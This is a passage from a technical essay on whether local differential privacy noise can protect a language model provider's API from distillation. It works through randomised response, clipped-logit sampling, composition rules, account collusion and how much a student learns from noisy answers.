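Randomised response rarely returns the true token when the vocabulary is large and ε is small, so an obvious remedy is to randomise only among the model's few most likely tokens. Majmudar and colleagues suggest this kind of reduction as future work. Text-generation software often already draws only from the k highest-scoring tokens, a method called top-k sampling, because this improves the writing. With three candidates and ε = 1, randomised response would return the true token 58% of the time, compared with 0.0027% for the full vocabulary.

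The shortlist breaks the privacy guarantee because it depends on the secret. Suppose the provider's model has the shortlist "door", "book" and "window" after "She closed the", while another possible model has "door", "gate" and "shop". A customer who receives "book" can rule out the other model, which never produces it. The probability of "book" is positive under the first model and zero under the second, so no finite e^ε can bound the ratio. *InvisibleInk* (Vinod, Pillutla and Thakurta, 2025) describes this as a token that can "jump out" of the list when the secret changes, with an infinite loss of privacy. The small allowance δ does not restore the guarantee either, since it would have to be at least as large as the probability of receiving "book".

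The loss also shows up in experiments. Utpala, Hooker and Chen (2023), in *Locally Differentially Private Document Generation Using Zero Shot Prompting*, had language models paraphrase reviews to hide their authors from a classifier. They note that their guarantee requires drawing from the entire vocabulary. For one model at a temperature of 1.75, limiting the choice to 40 tokens made the paraphrased film reviews more useful but also made their authors easier to identify. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score for recovering a review's sentiment rose from 0.36 to 0.64, and the score for identifying its author rose from 0.05 to 0.27.

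A shortlist is safe if it comes from something other than the secret. In the method of Ghazi and colleagues, the provider would take the k likeliest answers according to public information, such as the predictions of a public model. If the true answer is on this list, the provider applies k-ary randomised response within it. If it isn't, the provider returns a random entry. The optimal procedure picks the k that maximises the chance of returning the truth:

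w(k) = e^ε / (e^ε + k − 1) × (total prior probability of the k likeliest answers)

Suppose a public model assigns probabilities of 70.5% to "door", 26.0% to "book" and 3.5% to "window". At ε = 2, w is 70.5% for a list of one word, 85.0% for two and 78.7% for three, so the provider should use two. At ε = 0.5, w is 70.5%, 60.1% and 45.2% respectively, so the best list contains only "door", and the API returns "door" whatever the provider's own model would have output. Including "book" is worthwhile only if e^ε exceeds the ratio of the prior probability of "door" to that of "book", which here requires ε above 1.

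This is a sensible way to protect survey answers, where the prior is usually right and the aim is to get the most accurate data. It is less attractive for a provider. With a small budget, the optimal procedure returns the public model's guess, so that is what the provider sells. With a larger budget, the procedure still can't return a word missing from the public model's list, and those are the cases where a better model would be most useful.

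### Ordinary sampling as a privacy mechanism

The random draw behind each token can itself count towards the guarantee. Mattern, Weggenmann and Kerschbaum (2022), in *The Limits of Word Level Differential Privacy*, point out that sampling with softmax is a case of the exponential mechanism, a standard method by McSherry and Talwar for choosing privately from a set of options. It picks an option v with a probability proportional to

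exp( ε · u(v) / (2Δ) )

where u(v) is the option's score and Δ is the most that any score can change when the secret changes. Softmax makes the probability proportional to exp(z(v)/T). The two match if the logits are the scores and ε = 2Δ/T. If all logits lie within a range of width b, then Δ is at most b, and each token costs

ε ≤ 2b/T

The factor of 2 appears because changing the secret can raise one token's weight by a factor of e^(b/T) and also shrink the combined weight of all the others by the same factor. The secret is the set of scores behind the token, not a token already drawn. RAPPOR rejects the exponential mechanism because a browser lacks the information to score the possible values, whereas a language model scores all of them.

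Raw logits are unbounded. *Mask-Free Privacy Extraction and Rewriting* (2026) notes that this makes Δ infinite in theory, and that the usual solution is to clip the logits to a fixed range, as Amin and colleagues did. Before clipping, they shifted all the logits so that the highest was at the top of the range. This shift leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged and allows a range half as wide without distortion.

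A narrow range harms the text by raising the scores of tens of thousands of nonsensical tokens close to that of the best token. With 100,000 tokens and a temperature of 1, a width of 1 gives the top token a probability of at most 0.0027%, for a budget of 2 per token. A width of 10 allows 18% for a budget of 20, and a width of 13.7 allows 90% for a budget of 27.4. A width of 20 leaves ordinary text almost undisturbed, but it requires a budget of 40 per token, or 20,000 for a 500-token answer. Raising the temperature instead of narrowing the range doesn't change this tradeoff, which depends only on b/T, the width divided by the temperature.

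For the same 90%, this bound is twice the budget that k-ary randomised response needs. But when the sampler departs from the top token, it often picks a sensible alternative, whereas randomised response can replace the token with any other in the vocabulary. *ER-AE* (2019) proposes a two-set version of the exponential mechanism for large vocabularies, but its guarantee is ε + ln s for s possible outputs, which adds 11.5 for 100,000 tokens.

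Most researchers who use sampling in this way want to hide who wrote a document. A model paraphrases the document, and the guarantee makes any two source documents hard to tell apart. *DP-GTR* (2025) gives the privacy budget for n tokens as 2nb/T, the same rule that Utpala and colleagues prove, and *DP-MLM* (2024) applies the one-token formula to models that fill in missing words. The formula would work equally well for a provider hiding its model's scores. A comparison of four papers shows that the published settings need careful reading. Two of them, *Just Rewrite It Again* (2024) and *With Privacy, Size Matters* (2025), apply Utpala and colleagues' method to the same model, FLAN-T5-Large.

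| Work | Model | Logits | Temperature | Stated ε per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mattern and colleagues | GPT-2, trained to paraphrase | limited to 0 to 1 | 0.1 to 20 | 0.05 to 10 |
| Utpala and colleagues | ChatGPT | hidden by the API | 1 to 2 | none |
| Utpala and colleagues | six open models | mostly unclipped | 0.75 to 1.75 | none |
| *Just Rewrite It Again* | FLAN-T5-Large | measured range | not given | 137 and 206 |
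| *With Privacy, Size Matters* | FLAN-T5-Large | clipped to −95 to 8, rescaled to 0 to 1 | 1.25 to 1.75 | 1.14 to 1.6 |

The last two rows differ by a factor of about a hundred. Logits ranging from −95 to 8 have a width of 103, so the budget is 2 × 103 divided by the temperature, which gives 137 at a temperature of 1.5 and 206 at a temperature of 1. Rescaling the same logits to a width of 1 gives 1.33 at a temperature of 1.5. Both calculations are correct, but they describe different samplers. Dividing the logits by 103 has the same effect as raising the temperature from 1.5 to about 155, at which no token can be twice as likely as any other. A sampler that used the rescaled logits would produce almost random words. A provider that quotes the lower figure should be able to show that customers' answers come from the rescaled logits.

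The same question applies to the results of Mattern and colleagues. Their formula gives ε = 2/T for logits between 0 and 1, although their results are labelled 1/T. With logits in that range, their highest temperature, 20, would put every token's probability within about 5% of every other's, so sampling would be almost uniform over GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens. Yet they report a perplexity of 37 for the paraphrased film reviews, slightly better than the originals' 45. Almost uniform sampling could not produce such fluent text, so it is hard to believe that the sampler worked as the formula assumes.

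Utpala and colleagues ran most of their tests without clipping because ChatGPT does not expose its logits. They argue that the guarantee still holds because a computer can store only finite numbers. That is true, but they ran the open models in a 16-bit format whose largest value is 65,504, which gives a bound of about 262,000 per token at a temperature of 1. They judged privacy by the success of attacks rather than by this bound. When they clipped the logits of one 7-billion-parameter model at a temperature of 0.75, the sentiment score fell from 0.71 to 0.65 and the author-identification score fell from 0.53 to 0.45.

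Vinod and colleagues reduce the privacy budget that clipping needs by clipping only the difference between the private logits and a public set. This way, the budget isn't used on grammar and common knowledge. Their private and public logits come from the same model with and without a sensitive document. A limit of ±1 left over 95% of the values unchanged, whereas plain clipping needed about ±8.

A provider hiding its whole model would need someone else's model as the public one, and the private model's logits would probably depart further from it. With the same limit of ±1 on these departures, any two private models could differ by at most 2 in each logit. At a temperature of 1, the privacy budget would therefore be at most 4 per token, or 2,000 for a 500-token answer. The public model would keep the text fluent, but the private model could change the relative odds of two tokens by at most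 a factor of e², or about 7.4. If the public model made a wrong token 100 times as likely as the right one, the wrong token would still be at least 13 times as likely after the correction.

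## Adding up the budget over repeated queries

Keeping 90% of the tokens correct in a 500-token answer uses a privacy budget of 6,850, and the distiller in the running example collects 16 million such answers. Composition theorems give the total budget when several releases depend on the same secret. In distillation the secret is the model, so the total limits how far all the answers together can shift the odds that they came from the provider's model rather than some other one.

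### The basic rule

The basic rule is to add. If k answers each have a budget of ε, then together they have

ε_total = kε

*Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (Steinke, 2022) gives a short proof of this rule. The noise in each answer is independent, so the probability of a series of answers is the product of the individual probabilities. Each of these can differ between two secrets by a factor of at most e^ε, so the product over k answers can differ by a factor of at most e^(kε). The rule still holds if the distiller reads each answer before choosing the next prompt. Training a student on the answers can't raise the total privacy loss, because the training uses nothing else from the teacher.

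At 13.7 per token, the total budget for 8 billion tokens is about 110 billion. *RAPPOR* reports that budgets in earlier research ranged from 0.01 to 10.

### The advanced rule and its square root

The basic rule assumes that every answer shifts the odds in the same direction, which noisy answers rarely do. In *RAPPOR*'s example, one person answers a two-coin survey 100 times and says "yes" 75 times. The rule allows the odds to shift by a factor of 3^100, but they shift by only 3^50 because the 25 "no" answers cancel 25 of the "yes" answers. A shift of 3^100 would require 100 true answers in a row, which has a probability of about 3 in 10 trillion.

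A provider that ignores outcomes as rare as this can prove a smaller total. The allowance δ is the probability that the provider ignores, which Steinke describes as a failure probability. Mironov (2017), in *Rényi Differential Privacy*, points out that the same value of δ can cover two very different failures. The odds may shift a little further than e^ε allows, which leaves some deniability, or the secret may come out completely.

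Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, quote the standard advanced rule, which dates from 2010. For k releases that each have a budget of ε and no δ of their own,

ε_total = ε√(2k ln(1/δ)) + kε(e^ε − 1)

With ε = 0.01, k = 10,000 and δ = 10^−6, the first term is 5.26 and the second is 1.01. The total is about 6.3, compared with 100 under the basic rule.

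The square root arises because the effects of true and false answers mostly cancel. In binary randomised response, each true answer moves the logarithm of the odds by +ε and each false one by −ε. At ε = 0.01, an answer is true with probability 50.25%, so the running sum is a random walk with a slight upward drift. After 10,000 answers, the drift is 0.5 and the standard deviation, ε√k, is 1. The remaining factor, √(2 ln(1/δ)) or about 5.3, is the number of standard deviations the rule allows so that at most one outcome in a million falls outside.

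At ε = 1 the answers are true 73% of the time and there is much less cancelling. The drift over 10,000 steps is about 4,600, with a standard deviation of only 89. The second term of the formula allows about 17,200 for this drift, which is far too much. The total is 17,700, worse than the 10,000 from simple addition. Whenever ε is above ln 2 (0.69), the second term alone exceeds kε, so the advanced rule can't help. *Concurrent Composition of Differential Privacy* (2021) states the theorem only for k below 1/ε², which means fewer than 10,000 releases at ε = 0.01 and fewer than one at ε = 1.

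Later versions estimate the drift better. Steinke replaces the second term with kε²/2. Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath replace it with kε(e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1), the exact drift of binary randomised response, and use the basic total whenever that is smaller. The table applies all four rules with δ = 10^−6.

| ε per release | Releases | Basic rule | Advanced rule of 2010 | Steinke | Kairouz and colleagues |
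|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 100 | 6.3 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 17,700 | 5,500 | 5,100 |
| 13.7 | 8 billion | 1.1 × 10^11 | 9.8 × 10^16 | 7.5 × 10^11 | 1.1 × 10^11 |

The last row is the running example, where no formula gives a lower total than simple addition. The provider could instead start from a total it would be willing to advertise, such as 10, and work backwards. Each token would then get a budget of 1.25 × 10^−9 under the basic rule, or about 1.7 × 10^−5 under the advanced rule, some 13,000 times as much. With either budget, the true token would appear about once in 100,000 positions, as often as if the provider drew tokens at random.

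The δs add up too. If each answer has a δ of one in a million, 16 million answers have a combined δ of 16, and any δ of 1 or more permits complete disclosure. The sharper formula of Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath lowers the total to 0.9999999, which is no better in practice. Randomised response avoids the problem because it needs no δ for a single answer, but defences that add Gaussian (bell-curve) noise do need one.

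### Rényi accounting

The advanced rule is awkward for a system that makes many different kinds of release, because every application requires a new choice of δ and the possible combinations multiply. Mironov's alternative, Rényi differential privacy, postpones that choice to the end. It compares the output probabilities P and Q under two secrets by averaging a power of their ratio:

D_α(P‖Q) = (1/(α − 1)) · ln E_Q[(P/Q)^α]

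Here E_Q is the average over outputs drawn from Q, and the order α > 1 sets how much weight rare, very revealing outputs get. As α goes to infinity, only the largest ratio counts and the measure becomes the ordinary ε. For any fixed α, the values for successive releases add, and the provider converts the sum once into an ε and a δ. The running sum ρ that Amin and colleagues kept for their synthetic text works in nearly the same way.

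Rényi accounting is generally tighter than the advanced rule. *The Complexity of Computing the Optimal Composition of Differential Privacy* (2015) includes a comparison in which the advanced rule gave totals 30–40% above the best possible. Newer accountants track the whole distribution of the privacy loss numerically and are usually tighter than Rényi accounting. Bok (2026), in *Can Rényi Accountants Beat Lossless Accountants for DP-SGD?*, reports that software libraries offer both Rényi and numerical accountants, and finds settings in private training where an improved Rényi bound gives the better guarantee.

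A provider of 500-token answers would gain little from any of this. When k-ary randomised response keeps 90% of tokens, each kept token adds 13.7 to the privacy loss. The other 10% are replaced with random tokens, nearly all of which were equally likely under both secrets and so add nothing. The average loss is 12.3 per token, so exact accounting would lower the total from 1.1 × 10^11 to about 9.9 × 10^10.

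### The same prompt, a paraphrase and a different prompt

These totals assume that every answer has new noise and gives new evidence about the model. But if a distiller repeats a prompt exactly and the provider returns a stored answer, as in RAPPOR's memoisation, the loss stays at 6,850 however often the distiller asks.

A paraphrased prompt bypasses a store that looks up prompts by their exact wording. "Write a function that reverses a list" and "Give me code that puts a list in reverse order" call for nearly the same answer, but the store has no entry for the second. The provider therefore draws fresh noise, and the budgets add up for what is almost a single secret. With a yes-or-no content filter at ε = ln 3, sending 100 rewordings of one comment would reveal about as much as asking one person the same survey question 100 times. If each query uses a budget of 6,850, 10,000 variations on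 one prompt use 68.5 million. In February, Anthropic reported tens of thousands of variations on one prompt.

The provider could match prompts by meaning and return the stored answer for any prompt that is similar enough. If the test is loose, a customer who needs code to reverse a list in place might get code that makes a reversed copy. A distiller can get around a strict test by rewording the prompt until it counts as new.

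Memoisation can't help with a different prompt, such as a request for a function that sorts a list, because there is no earlier answer to reuse. If each answer is a separate secret, each request has its own budget of 6,850 and the budgets aren't added together. But the same parameters produced both answers, so the answers are correlated. A model that checks for an empty list in one function will probably do so in the other, so someone who has seen the first can make a better guess at the second. Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath assume independent secrets when several people each randomise their own data, and explain that this is necessary. Without independence, one person's report can reveal another's secret even if the other person reveals nothing.

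For n queries, the limits are as follows.

| What the distiller sends | Budget for one answer | Budget for the model |
|---|---|---|
| The same prompt, with a stored answer | 6,850 | 6,850 |
| n paraphrases of one prompt | up to 6,850n | 6,850n |
| n different prompts | 6,850 for each answer | 6,850n |

*AlignDP* treats tokens as independent, but acknowledges that language models generate correlated sequences and that extending the protection to them is difficult.

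*RAPPOR* suggests two remedies for values that change but remain correlated, such as an age in days. The collector can stop after a certain number of reports, or the noise can increase exponentially. Halving the budget for each new answer would keep the total below twice the first answer's budget, however many answers followed. But the chatbot's second answer would then have a budget of 6.85 per token and contain the true token at fewer than 1% of positions. The provider therefore has to limit the number of answers instead, and decide whose queries count towards the limit.

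### Budgets for each account and for everyone

Counting the privacy budget separately for each account fails when accounts share their answers. *Auditing Privacy in Multi-Tenant RAG under Account Collusion* (Burnat, 2026) analyses this problem for services in which a language model looks up documents in an organisation's private collection before answering. The secret is whether the collection contains a particular document, and the service adds Gaussian noise to the scores used to choose documents. Burnat proves that k accounts that pool their results are equivalent to one account with k times as many queries.

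Because each query in that setting has a very small budget, the total grows roughly with √k rather than k. Burnat gives a joint ε of 3.16 for ten accounts with ε = 1 each, and 7.07 for fifty. These figures omit the second term of the bound, which raises them to about 3.9 and 10.7. For the 24,000 accounts in Anthropic's February report, the second term would dominate and the bound would be about 1,900. That is far below the 24,000 from simple addition, but still much too large for a useful guarantee. If each account had a δ of one in a million, the accounts would together add 0.024 to the joint δ, a 2.4% allowance for failure.

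A chatbot wouldn't benefit from the square root, because its budget per answer is far too large. An average account in the February campaigns, with about 670 exchanges, would use a total budget of 4.6 million. All 24,000 accounts together would use 1.1 × 10^11, the same total as if one account had sent every prompt.

Burnat proposes choosing the largest group of colluding accounts that the guarantee should cover and dividing the target by the square root of the group's size. For a target of 10 and a group of 24,000, each account would get a budget of about 0.065 for all its queries. The provider would also need to know how large such groups can be, and Burnat acknowledges that the method for estimating this may fail when colluding accounts deliberately vary their behaviour.

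With a single budget for all customers, the provider doesn't need to know who owns which account. *AlignDP* includes such a budget and argues that it prevents repeated queries from accumulating much leakage, but doesn't specify its size. A global budget of 10 would not cover one token at 90% accuracy. The provider could set the budget at 1.1 × 10^11 to stop the distiller after 16 million answers, but honest customers draw on the same budget. If they received 100 million answers a day, they would use it up in less than four hours.

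The provider would then have to turn everyone away or start a new budget, which would also let the distiller continue. A competitor could send queries just to exhaust the budget and shut the service down.

### A budget that ends in refusal is a quota

Suppose each account has a privacy budget of 6.85 million and each answer uses 6,850. The service refuses further queries after 1,000 answers. In general, a budget of B allows B/c answers if each answer uses c. The provider could set the same limit by contract, without adding noise to the answers.

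The noise makes those 1,000 answers worse by replacing about 50 tokens in each, but it doesn't reduce how many answers the distiller gets. The refusal limits that number, but like other quotas it can be avoided by spreading queries across many accounts, and the average account in the February campaigns would never have reached the limit.

Unlike an ordinary quota, a privacy budget lasts longer when the answers are noisier, so a customer could accept lower accuracy in return for more text. The gain is small, though, because the budget used per token changes very little over the range where the text is still readable. Going from 90% correct tokens to 50% lowers it from 13.7 to 11.5, so the customer would receive only 19% more text in return for five times the error rate.

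### What a very large total means

A total budget of 1.1 × 10^11 limits the ratio between two probabilities to e^(1.1 × 10^11), a number with about 48 billion digits. Since no probability can exceed 1, this limit rules out practically nothing. The guarantee is uninformative even for a single token, because ε limits the information per token to 13.7 nats, while a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry at most ln 100,000, or 11.5 nats, even without noise.

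However, the total is only an upper limit on what leaked, and the actual leak can be much smaller. If a model answered every prompt with the same refusal, the basic rule would still give a total of 1.1 × 10^11 after 16 million noisy answers, although the distiller would have learned only that the model refuses. The rules assume that the two secrets being compared differ at every position. But two capable models often choose the same next token, and those positions give no evidence about which model produced the text.

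Burnat's experiments show how wide the gap can be. The attack's score runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for certainty. With ε = 4 per account, the score rose from 0.53 with one account to only 0.64 with twenty, even though the joint ε for twenty accounts is at least 18. The attackers in that test saw the service's noisy scores. In a larger test with a million passages, attackers who saw only which five passages the service retrieved did little better than guessing.

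Distilling a model is easier than looking for one document, because almost any answer contains some evidence of the model's skill. Burnat's results are therefore no reason to expect a student to learn as little as someone looking for a document would. With a total budget this large, the provider can't guarantee protection, and only evidence about actual students can show whether the noise still protects the model.

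## Estimating what a distiller learns from noisy answers

A student model learns patterns that recur across many answers. Independent random errors don't form such patterns, so the distiller doesn't need to know which answers are wrong. How much the student learns depends on how many answers show the same pattern and how noisy each one is.

### Averaging over different prompts

Suppose an API labels code "bug" or "no bug" and randomises each label at ε = ln 3, so customers get the teacher's label 75% of the time. The teacher flags any function that divides by the length of a list without checking that the list isn't empty. A distiller sends 100 different functions with this flaw and 100 that include the check. On average, the API labels 75 of the flawed functions and 25 of the others "bug". This gap of 50 percentage points is about eight times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to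 be chance.

The student has to fit all 200 labels with one set of parameters. The code gives no clue about which labels the provider flipped, so the student could match those only by memorising individual functions. If it learns the teacher's rule instead, it can correctly label nearly every new function of this kind, even though the distiller never asked about the same function twice.

### Correcting for the noise

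The tax survey's correction, 2(Y − 0.25), is one case of a general formula. If the provider returns the true answer with probability t and the opposite one otherwise, and a share Y of the answers are "yes", the estimate of the true share is

π̂ = (Y − (1 − t)) / (2t − 1)

For k possible answers, let f be the probability of each particular false answer. The estimated share of answer v is then

p̂(v) = (Y(v) − f) / (t − f)

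The API that sorts emails into four departments has 90% accuracy, so f is 3.3%. If 40% of emails belong to billing, about 38% come back labelled "billing". The formula then gives (0.38 − 0.033) / (0.9 − 0.033), or 40%. In small samples, it can give negative shares for rare answers. Kairouz and colleagues tested ways to repair such estimates and found that replacing them with the nearest valid set of probabilities worked best when a few values were much more common than the rest. Next-token probabilities usually have that shape.

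A student can apply the same correction while it trains. Let ℓ(y) be its penalty if the true label is y, and let ȳ be the opposite label. When the API returns y, the corrected penalty is

ℓ̃(y) = ( t·ℓ(y) − (1 − t)·ℓ(ȳ) ) / (2t − 1)

At t = 0.75, this is 1.5 times the penalty for the label received minus half the penalty for the other label. Suppose the student gives "bug" a probability of 90%. Its ordinary penalty is 0.105 if the truth is "bug" and 2.303 if it is "no bug". The corrected penalty is −0.993 when the distiller receives "bug" and 3.401 when it receives "no bug". If the truth is "bug", the distiller receives "bug" 75% of the time and "no bug" 25% of the time, so the corrected penalty averages 0.105, the same as with clean labels.

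For text, the student can instead add the provider's noise to its own predictions. If the API replaces each token, with probability 1 − λ, by a random one from a vocabulary of k, the student can train on

−log( λ·s(y) + (1 − λ)/k )

where s(y) is the probability it gives to the token y. The blended predictions fit the released tokens best when s equals the teacher's own probabilities.

Both corrections require knowing the noise level. Even if the provider keeps it secret, a distiller can measure it by sending prompts whose answers it already knows. With 10,000 such prompts, an estimate of t near 75% has a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points.

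Ghazi and colleagues analysed corrected training on randomised labels for convex problems, a class that includes logistic regression but not neural networks. For ε below 1, they show that the student's excess loss is at most of the order of K/(ε√n) for K possible labels and n examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. A distiller can therefore offset a halving of ε by collecting four times as many labels. The bound does not include the number of parameters.

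### How much a noisy answer is worth

The correction removes the bias but magnifies the random error. Suppose a distiller estimates a share from n noisy answers and the answers split roughly evenly between "yes" and "no". The variance of Y is about 1/(4n). Dividing by 2t − 1 in the correction divides the variance by the square of that number, so

noisy variance = 1 / (4n(2t − 1)²)

With m clean answers, the variance would be 1/(4m). The two are equal when m = n(2t − 1)². Since t = e^ε / (1 + e^ε), this gives the effective sample size, the number of clean answers that would teach as much:

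m = n · ( (e^ε − 1) / (e^ε + 1) )²

The table applies this to 16 million answers.

| ε per answer | Correct answers for users | Equivalent clean answers | Standard error of the estimated share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6 | 99% | 15.4 million | 0.013 points |
| 2 | 88% | 9.3 million | 0.016 points |
| ln 3 (1.1) | 75% | 4 million | 0.025 points |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | about 40,000 | 0.25 points |
| 0.01 | 50.25% | about 400 | 2.5 points |

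When noise cuts users' advantage over a coin toss to some fraction of a perfect service's, it cuts the effective size of the distiller's dataset to the square of that fraction. At ε = ln 3, users keep half of the advantage and the distiller keeps a quarter of its effective data. To leave the distiller with a hundredth, the provider would have to cut the users' advantage to a tenth, which means 55% correct answers. The distiller loses proportionally more than users do, but it can compensate by collecting more answers, while users bear the loss on every answer. At ε = ln 3, it would need 64 million answers to match 16 million clean ones, which would take 40 days instead of ten at the average rate alleged against Alibaba. At ε = 0.1, it would need 6.4 billion answers and about 11 years, but only 52.5% of the answers users received would be correct.

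The formula assumes that:

- each answer has its own independent noise;
- the distiller knows the noise level;
- the prompts share a pattern that the student is able to represent;
- "yes" and "no" are about equally common.

The last condition matters most. If only 1% of true answers are "yes", the provider's false "yes" answers far outnumber the true ones. At ε = ln 3, 16 million noisy answers are worth about 208,000 clean ones rather than 4 million. The table therefore gives an upper limit on what noisy answers are worth for estimating a share.

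A share is also only one part of a skill. A distiller copying a code reviewer has to learn many rules and needs enough examples of each. If the teacher always gives the same verdict on a pattern, the distiller could learn that verdict from one clean answer. At ε = ln 3, it would need a majority vote over 19 noisy answers to be right 99% of the time. Sixteen million answers would be enough to learn about 840,000 patterns with that accuracy, if the distiller knew which prompts involved the same pattern.

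### From yes-or-no answers to text

For single tokens, the same calculation uses t − f in place of 2t − 1. It matches Kairouz and colleagues' result for k-ary randomised response when all k values are equally common. With a vocabulary of 100,000 and the running example's 8 billion tokens, it gives the following values.

| ε per token | True token returned | Equivalent clean tokens |
|---|---|---|
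| 13.7 | 90% | 6.5 billion |
| 11.5 | 50% | 2 billion |
| 10 | 18% | 260 million |
| 5 | 0.15% | 17,000 |
| 1 | 0.0027% | 2 |

Noise can therefore destroy nearly all of a text's value to a student, but only at settings that turn the text into gibberish. When 90% of tokens are correct, the distiller loses less than a fifth of its data by this measure.

The table treats all tokens as draws from one fixed list of frequencies, but in real text the right next token depends on everything before it, and the noise damages that context too. Ten tokens in a row survive only 35% of the time when 90% of tokens are correct, and about once in a thousand attempts when 50% are. The harm also depends on when the provider adds the noise. If the provider corrupts a clean answer after the teacher has written it, the student trains on correct next tokens that follow contexts the teacher never received. If the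 provider corrupts each token as the teacher writes, the teacher generates the next token from the corrupted text, so the student at least gets the teacher's real continuation of that text. No formula as simple as the one for yes-or-no answers covers either case.

A distiller also has an advantage that an interviewer lacks, because its student usually starts as a competent language model. It can use that model to spot the random tokens. If the student's starting model gives the released token a probability of p, the chance that the token is genuine is roughly

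λp / ( λp + (1 − λ)/k )

At λ = 0.9 and k = 100,000, genuine and random tokens are equally likely when p is about one in a million. If a model gives "book" a probability of 26% after "She closed the", the chance that "book" is genuine is more than 99.999%. A token with a probability of one in a billion is genuine less than 0.1% of the time, and the distiller can delete or replace it. This filter would remove much of the noise from ordinary prose. It would do worse with an obscure name that the teacher has learned and the student hasn't. If the student's model gives the correct name a probability of one in 10 million, the formula gives an 8% chance that the name is genuine, and the filter would probably discard it.

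### What no distiller can overcome

These calculations assume particular methods, and a distiller might find better ones. *Local Privacy, Data Processing Inequalities, and Minimax Rates* (Duchi, Jordan and Wainwright, 2013) proves limits that apply to every method. It studies the minimax rate, the smallest worst-case error any estimator can guarantee with the best randomiser for the task.

Their argument begins with two possible sources of data, P and P′, which could be two possible teachers. The total variation distance TV is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two give to any event. After randomisation, the reports follow distributions M and M′. The Kullback–Leibler divergence D measures the average evidence that one report provides for one source over the other. For any ε-LDP randomiser,

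D(M‖M′) + D(M′‖M) ≤ min(4, e^(2ε)) · (e^ε − 1)² · TV²

Suppose two teachers give opposite answers to every yes-or-no question, so TV is 1. At ε = 0.1, the limit is 0.0135 per answer, whatever method the distiller uses. Binary randomised response releases 0.0100, so the limit is close to what an actual randomiser releases.

Duchi and colleagues conclude that, for small budgets, LDP cuts the effective sample size from n to the order of nε². In many problems with d dimensions, such as estimating d averages at once, it falls to the order of nε²/d. These results would reassure a provider that could sell answers at such budgets. At a budget of 13.7 per token, the right-hand side of the inequality can reach about 3 trillion, which is too large to be a useful limit.

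The extra division by d applies when the noise hides a whole record. A distiller writes its own prompts, so only the responses are noisy. Duchi and colleagues analysed this case for linear regression with known inputs. When the inputs are well spread out, the best achievable error goes from about σ²d/n to σ²d/(nε²), where σ limits the natural scatter of the responses. Both errors grow in proportion to d, so the noise adds no further factor of d.

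Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *On Theoretical Limits of Learning with Label Differential Privacy*, reached a similar result for classification. When only the labels are noisy, the student's excess error falls at the same rate as with clean data, except that n is multiplied by the smaller of ε² and 1. The upper bound on this error depends on the number of classes K only through ln K, because the student only has to pick out the most likely class. Learning is much slower when the inputs are private as well. With ten input features and typical smoothness assumptions, halving the excess error takes 64 times as much data if only the labels are private and 2,048 times as much if the inputs are too.

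These rates apply to smooth relationships between a modest number of features and a label. A chatbot prompt can't be described by so few features, so we can't use the rates to predict how many answers a distiller needs. They do show that LDP hinders a learner less when the noise is added only to answers.

#### Skills that averages do not reveal

Some patterns can be almost impossible to learn through LDP. *What Can We Learn Privately?* (Kasiviswanathan, Lee et al., 2008) proved that local algorithms can learn exactly what statistical-query algorithms can learn, up to a polynomial factor in the amount of data. A statistical-query algorithm never sees individual examples. It queries averages, such as the share of functions that contain a division and carry the label "bug", and receives each one with an error of at most τ.

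A local learner can answer such a query by averaging noisy reports from a number of examples proportional to 1/(ε²τ²). Conversely, someone who knows only averages can imitate an ε-LDP randomiser, because its output depends only weakly on its input. They draw a report for an arbitrary input, then accept it with a probability, calculated from an average, that corrects for the arbitrary choice of input. A local learner therefore gains nothing from individual reports that it could not have obtained from averages.

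Parity is the standard example of a rule that can't be learned from averages. The rule's output is whether a secret subset of the input's d bits contains an odd or even number of 1s. A nearly correct guess at the subset predicts the output no better than a random guess, so the learner can't tell from averages that it is getting closer. For 90 bits, a result that Kasiviswanathan and colleagues cite rules out learners that use up to about a billion queries, each with a tolerance of at least one in a billion. With noiseless answers, about 100 random examples would usually be enough, because each gives one linear equation.

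This limit protects less of a model than it might appear to. Kasiviswanathan and colleagues hide the inputs as well as the labels, and point out that learners are strictly more powerful when only the labels are noisy. *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model* gives an algorithm for learning parity from noisy labels in slightly less than exponential time. It also notes that any statistical-query algorithm can be converted automatically into one that tolerates random label errors.

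A distiller can do much better still by choosing its prompts. To find out whether a bit belongs to the secret set, it sends a random input, then the same input with that bit flipped. The true answers differ only if the bit matters. At ε = ln 3, comparing the two noisy answers gives the right conclusion 62.5% of the time. With 200 such pairs for each of 90 bits, or 36,000 queries, a majority vote recovers the whole rule with about 98% probability, and the distiller doesn't have to repeat a prompt. A provider could therefore rely on the parity result only for a skill that can't be learned from averages even when the distiller chooses the prompts.

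### Students trained on randomised labels

Experiments with image classifiers show how far a student can outperform its noisy labels. Ghazi and colleagues applied k-ary randomised response once to every label in CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes. They then trained an ordinary neural network on the noisy labels, using a method that helps with such noise. They did the same with CIFAR-100, which has as many images but 100 classes. The table compares their test accuracies with the expected share of correct labels at each privacy budget.

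| ε | CIFAR-10: correct labels | CIFAR-10: student's accuracy | CIFAR-100: correct labels | CIFAR-100: student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 60.0% | 2.7% | not reported |
| 2 | 45% | 82.4% | 6.9% | not reported |
| 3 | 69% | 89.9% | 17% | 21.0% |
| 4 | 86% | 92.6% | 36% | 46.3% |
| 6 | 98% | 93.6% | 80% | 68.3% |
| 8 | 99.7% | 94.7% | 97% | 73.6% |
| No noise | 100% | 95.0% | 100% | 76.4% |

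At ε = 2, more than half of the CIFAR-10 labels were wrong, yet the student classified 82.4% of new images correctly. An honest customer buying labels at the same ε would have received correct labels 45% of the time. The student could learn from the noisy labels because the errors were spread over nine classes, so the correct class was still the most common label among similar images.

The noise did more damage on CIFAR-100, where each class had only 500 images and the wrong labels were spread over 99 classes. At ε = 3, the student was barely more accurate than its noisy labels, and it lost almost three-quarters of the accuracy it would have had with clean ones. LDP can therefore hold a student back when the dataset is small and there are many possible answers. A distiller with 16 million answers has far more data but also far more to learn. The students in these experiments also started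 untrained, unlike most students of language models.

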